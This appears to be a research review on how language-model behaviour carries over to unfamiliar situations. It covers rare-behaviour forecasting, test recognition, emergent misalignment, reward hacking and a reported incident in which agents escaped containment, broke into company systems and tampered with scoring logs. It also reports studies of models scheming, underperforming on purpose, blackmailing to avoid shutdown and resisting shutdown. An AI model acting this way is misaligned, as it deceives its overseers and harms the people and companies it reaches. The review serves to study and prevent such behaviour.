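*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested milder changes and found milder effects. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 27 percentage points across ten combinations of task and change. In one task, rephrasing the question templates cut accuracy from 98% to 71%, while in another, lengthening the input cut it only from 97% to 96%. The paper also tested methods for predicting which individual answers would be right after the change. Methods based on the internal features that cause the model's answers were more robust than methods based on other information, such as the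 model's confidence, but they require someone to identify those features first. Predicting individual answers is more useful than fitting a line through average scores, because it could warn a user about a particular answer.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary loss on familiar text predicted performance on unfamiliar text better than the geometry of models' internal representations did. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that models that do well on familiar data also tend to do well on unfamiliar data.

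A good result on a single unfamiliar test is poor evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar situations in general. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) checked whether models' results on different unfamiliar tests rose and fell together after removing the effect of their scores on familiar data. Some pairs of tests were strongly positively correlated, but others were negatively correlated, so that better results on one went with worse results on the other.

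### Forecasting rare behaviour

Behaviour too rare to show up in a small test can still be likely in heavy use. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring the probability that each request produces the behaviour, instead of recording only whether the behaviour occurred. They call this the request's elicitation probability and estimate it by sampling many answers to the request or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular answer. A request the model has refused every time so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

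They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for the riskiest requests,

log n = a · (−log(−log Q(n))) + c

where a and c are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In practice, this means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the one-in-100 value is 0.000001 and the one-in-1,000 value is 0.0001. Using natural logarithms, −log Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a factor of two-thirds. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, although nothing in the test came near that.

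To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model too early.

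Jones and colleagues tried the same method on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it questions with two possible answers. In one answer, the model would seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability that any instructions would lead the model to choose that answer, and their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above a half, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They warn that the model's choice between two given answers may not match what it does in a more open situation.

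More fundamentally, the method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new applications or attackers change their methods. They also never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in requests, because checking a larger forecast would have cost too much, but a popular model may receive billions of requests a day.

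In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a faster way to measure tiny probabilities than repeatedly sampling the original model. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. In 500 tries, the unsafe version gives it about 50 times, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The original would probably not give that answer in 500 tries. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

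A single answer to each request can also be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, an automated judge found 1.6% of the answers harmful. After 10,000 answers to each request, the judge had found at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. Some of this rise could come from the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests. Innocent rewordings of the requests also changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a very precise measurement for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

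### When the agent can recognise the test

A test may be an unusual situation for an agent. It may use invented company names, pose an unnaturally tidy problem, and have nobody waiting for the answer. If the agent's policy responds to such cues, its behaviour in the test can differ from its behaviour in use, even if the task is the same. This can happen without any intention to deceive. For example, a model that learned from many exam questions might use a different style to answer anything that looks like an exam.

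Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell source from target. Researchers who study "evaluation awareness" similarly use the language model itself as a classifier, to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including conversations and programming sessions. They asked 12 models questions about the transcripts, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. For each model, they selected up to five questions that best showed its ability to tell the two apart.

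Each model's result is an AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Such measurements are sensitive to the choice of models, questions and data. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real use depended on which model had written the transcript. Every judge, whatever its maker, rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered some AUROC figures by as much as 0.08. Their sample of real use comes from public sources and may not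 resemble any company's actual traffic.

A model may also recognise a test when asked about it but fail to notice it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming the models answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoided asking by training simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The classifiers distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. However, they may have relied on differences that don't affect the models' behaviour.

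How much test recognition matters depends on how it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests, and that it correctly identifies 80% of tests but mistakes 20% of real use for tests, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.89 allows. Testers will then observe misbehaviour in 0.2% of cases, while users will see it in 0.8%, four times the tested rate. The error can also go the other way. A model might act recklessly in a simulation because nobody can get hurt, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities.

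The evidence that real models behave like this is growing, but it is less exact than the evidence that they can recognise tests. Li and colleagues summarise several findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model's testing, said that the model mentioned being tested in 20% of cases at first and 80% by the end of training. If misbehaviour falls during the same training, including training designed to stop scheming, some of the fall may only mean that the model has become better at recognising tests.

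A model's written output is an unreliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. Apollo found that models which do not reason in writing before they answer mentioned evaluations less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of being evaluated. Interventions inside a model provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues report that two papers from 2025 and Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all found that strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed behaviour relevant to safety. So the recognition, or something closely tied to it, influences what these models do. It is harder to infer how they would behave in ordinary use, because artificially changing a model's internal activity creates another situation that its training did not contain.

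Testers can instead try to make tests more like real use. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 that a developer delete the last reply from each of a set of real conversations and have the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine messages, but the scores still depended about as much as before on which model had written the original conversation. They recommend starting from conversations with a model from the same family as the one being tested. A company can usually do this for a new version of its own model, but outside testers often have no such conversations.

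## Do a language model's trained values carry over to situations unlike its training?

Developers train language models to be honest, refuse dangerous requests and stay within their instructions. This training covers only a limited range of conversations and tasks, and developers hope the good behaviour will carry over to the rest. A model that is honest only in conversations like those it was trained on has learned something narrower than honesty. To measure how far behaviour carries over, researchers train a model on one narrow kind of behaviour, good or bad, and then test it on something unrelated.

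### Insecure code

Bad behaviour learned in one narrow task can spread to unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the reply included security flaws without mentioning them, although the user had not asked for any. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations that were not about programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment", where a misaligned answer is, roughly, a harmful one that goes against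 what the model's developers want.

Betley and colleagues also trained some comparison models on the same requests with secure replies, and others on the same insecure replies to users who had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither kind became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second kind had learned to write the same insecure code, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate purpose explains the code without implying that its writer is malicious.

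*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that the innocent purpose gives less protection than it seemed to. GPT-4.1 trained on the data with teaching requests gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were placed inside a message about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that message. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

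Mixing in good examples can hide the problem in a similar way. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when it was told to format its answers as Python code. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have concluded that both models were safe.

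### Harmless examples with harmful effects

Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when each training example is harmless. In a study from late 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Together, the 90 answers pointed to Hitler, whom the model already knew about from earlier training. All 90 questions asked for answers in an unusual format. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model took on Hitler's identity when a question asked for that format, but still called itself ChatGPT and behaved well in normal use. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format, and 11% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

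While training a commercial chatbot, OpenAI rewarded it for metaphors about creatures when its instructions gave it a "nerdy" personality. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the habit spread to other personalities, so that the chatbot mentioned goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant.

### How much it varies

Most studies of emergent misalignment use one or two models and a few dozen questions at most. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and used it on eight openly available models, each fine-tuned on 13 sets of data. They left out items on the subject of the training, so a model that had learned to write insecure code did not get credit for spreading when it wrote malware. If fine-tuning changes the rate of some misbehaviour from r to r′, they score the change as

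Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so Δ is 0.5.

The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relation to model size. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. The fine-tuning method was applied to a smaller part of Qwen3.8's network than of the other models' networks, which may be why its behaviour hardly changed. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the higher scores.

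The insecure code had less effect than its fame suggests. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of misaligned answers to the eight most commonly used questions was 0.00 after training on it, though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the larger test. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

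### When a model learns to cheat

Researchers wrote or chose the bad examples in these experiments, but a model can also discover bad behaviour by learning to hack its reward, as the boat in the racing game did. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of reward hacking that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. The experimenters gave models factual information about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement on tasks with rewards they could hack. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

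Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that the hack was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. This fits the result with the teaching requests. Exploiting a flaw with permission isn't cheating, so it teaches the model little about whether to cheat elsewhere.

But instructions that permit bad behaviour during training can later trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with instructions that asked for wrong answers. When later tests included the same instructions, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had written the wrong training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. They also tried to inoculate models against the Hitler persona by telling them during training to adopt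 an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of these models later called themselves Hitler when instructed, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Anthropic's method may leave fewer triggers because, unlike the models in these experiments, its models learned by reinforcement and reasoned in writing first. However, Anthropic's own study found a model that misbehaved only in some contexts after further training to make it behave well.

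A model trained to cheat on some tasks does not always visibly misbehave on others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. None of its answers on the main test counted as misaligned. But as it processed the test questions, an internal feature associated with toxic characters was more active than in a comparison model. The paper describes this as a possible early warning of misalignment.

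### Can good conduct spread too?

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training a model to show good traits in one set of conversations would improve its behaviour elsewhere. They wrote conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and education, that called for traits like honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded it for showing the traits. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it ordinary. The model trained on the conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

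In a stricter test, a model was trained on new conversations that were all about health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, though it still hacked often. A further control that used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations checked, so the reward mattered and not just the subject of the conversations.

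The new training also made the model refuse more often, at a rate of 23.9% on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Refusals do not explain the whole gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases that neither model refused. The model may also have become better at recognising tests. It did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. That smaller figure may be the better guide to ordinary use.

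Scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing to pursue aims its developers would not accept, is a harder case. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, on training against scheming, for the finding that models may deliberately underperform while appearing to behave well. Their own model improved on OpenAI's anti-scheming evaluations, but its refusals on them also rose by 10.2 points. A better score alone doesn't show whether the improvement comes from less scheming, more refusals or better concealment.

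The researchers also tried to undo the good training by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might give the same protection, so this comparison can't show that the protection came from the rewarded traits.

### Examples or reasons

Anthropic has studied what kind of training carries over best to new situations, after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Almost all of that training was chat, but in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with software tools. They think that a model without enough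 guidance falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced its rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. With new examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling this data, to about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), lowered the rate to about 1%.

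Training produced the same result with 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the narrower test had improved behaviour mostly in that kind of dilemma.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of giving reasons. Claude rewrote each reply in the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The rewriting may have added reasons, but it may also simply have improved the advice.

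A much smaller experiment separates the two possibilities better, and its result is puzzling. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects:

| What the maths answers included | Other answers in a box |
|---|---|
| Only the boxed answer and its working | 10.3% |
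| Also "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| Also a sentence saying that the question came from a larger set | 62.5% |

The sentence about a larger set of questions gives no reason to use a box, yet it produced about 62% of the improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Stating the rule worked best, but a developer who saw only the first two rows would overestimate how much the rule itself contributed.

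Richer traits showed a similar pattern. Models became more concerned about animal welfare when their training answers explained that concern more fully. They also resisted shutdown more strongly when the answers gave fuller reasons for staying in operation. So giving reasons for a trait can help it carry over to new situations, whether the trait is good or bad.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

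Researchers have proposed several explanations, and Domingues and colleagues describe the question as still contested. The main ones make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen in a new case |
|---|---|
| Training strengthens a character, or persona, that the model learned from text | The model does whatever that character would do |
| Training implies something about the intention behind the answers | The same answers spread less if they have an innocent purpose |
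| A broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one | The behaviour spreads unless training specifically discourages it |
| Training wears away earlier safety training | The model returns to how it behaved before that training |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that safety training wears away. That may explain why a model answers dangerous requests after fine-tuning, but it does not easily explain why a model without safety training would call itself Hitler. The persona explanation easily accounts for that. The teaching requests support the explanation based on intention, which is compatible with the persona explanation because an answer's apparent intention is a clue to who is giving it.

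There is also some evidence that broad changes are easier to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work that found that the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data with less error. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the fine-tuning process for one narrow task. They found no strong case in which the model learned the task equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere.

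Zhao and colleagues turned the persona explanation into a prediction. They suppose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour whatever instructions it receives, as well as more local personas for particular instructions. Training under instructions that call up something close to the default should then spread widely. They fine-tuned 120 models under 15 different sets of instructions and measured how narrow each learned behaviour was:

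narrowness = rate under the training instructions − average rate under other instructions

A trained behaviour's narrowness is how much less often it appears under other instructions than under the training instructions. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of replies under its training instructions and 30% under others, the narrowness is 60 points. Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each set of instructions moved the model's internal activity from its default. This distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for another, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in the first and a third in the second.

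They also intervened directly by training a model to respond under "playful" instructions as it did by default, then teaching it to flatter users under those instructions. This reduced the narrowness of the flattery from 26.0 to 5.6 points. In the other direction, a penalty for changing a reference persona reduced reward hacking after reinforcement learning from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every set of instructions they tested. The distance therefore seems to have an effect of its own, at least in models of this size.

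The explanations may describe the same change at different levels. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights associated with one harmful subject often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Those weights could be part of a harmful persona. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, may also affect how far misbehaviour spreads. In an artificial world in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misbehaviour on a hard task spread further when pretraining had included more of it, but the amount made little difference on an easy task.

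### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

Researchers can make useful predictions without settling on an explanation. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice, or to flatter users, on one subject and tested them on others. After the probit rescaling that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy, the rates of the trained behaviour on the training subject and on other subjects lay close to a straight line. Researchers could therefore use a model's rate on the subject it trained on to estimate its rate on another.

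Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so when the bad behaviour spread less, it was only because the model had learned it less well. Training only the last three layers of the network made the line for unsafe advice shallower. It made little difference for flattery, which was about as common on new subjects as on the old one. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the rates of a model they had left out, the line typically accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice.

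As with accuracy, drawing the line requires earlier results on the new subject, but examining the model's internal activity might remove that requirement. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) also uses internal activity, to predict which trained values will affect which others. Activity while a model applied a value in context predicted this better than a written description of the value did. Both methods could help developers choose what to test, but neither has been tested on predicting what an agent will do over several days in surroundings that nobody planned.

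### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. OpenAI says an unreleased research model was the main driver.

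OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents coordinated the break-in over several days on a message board they were not supposed to have. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

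The agents do not seem to have been trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the evaluation in Hugging Face's data. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt's account emphasizes the scoring system more than the answers, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a good score.

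One explanation is distribution shift. The agents had reduced safeguards, could talk to hundreds of other agents and had an opportunity to reach real companies, and their training may have included few situations like that. If this explanation is right, they would behave acceptably in more familiar conditions. The other explanation is that training had given them a habit of pursuing scores by whatever means worked, in which case they should also have cheated in other situations.

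There is considerable evidence that a single week of strange conditions can't account for all of the behaviour. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR, which evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

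However, a habit of pursuing scores does not explain why the cheating went so far this time. An agent that would cheat on an ordinary coding test may only be able to edit a file. The same habit is much more dangerous in an agent with strong hacking skills, many collaborators and a gap in its containment. Most plausibly, then, both explanations are right, and the agents pursued scores out of habit but went to such lengths because of the unusual conditions.

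OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products, but detecting unsafe behaviour does not change what the agent is trying to do. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its planned remedies include changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as tighter security.

The incident is weaker evidence that reward hacking had spread to unrelated misconduct, as it did in Anthropic's study. Breaking into a company is far worse than fooling a test, but the agents did it for the sake of the test. It is also unclear how they learned to cheat. If training sometimes rewarded successful cheats, the reward was at fault. If it rewarded only honest solutions, and the agents learned to pursue the score because a high score had always come with an honest solution, this was goal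 misgeneralisation, as with the coin. The outside investigation could not settle this because it covered too short a period. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July, but the behaviour had begun in May.

Researchers with access to the training records could check whether cheating had earned reward. They could also give the model the same tasks with and without a score, both in its usual surroundings and in a secure copy of the July conditions. Cheating in both places, but only when there was a score to gain, would point to the habit, while cheating only in the July conditions, with or without a score, would point to the shift.
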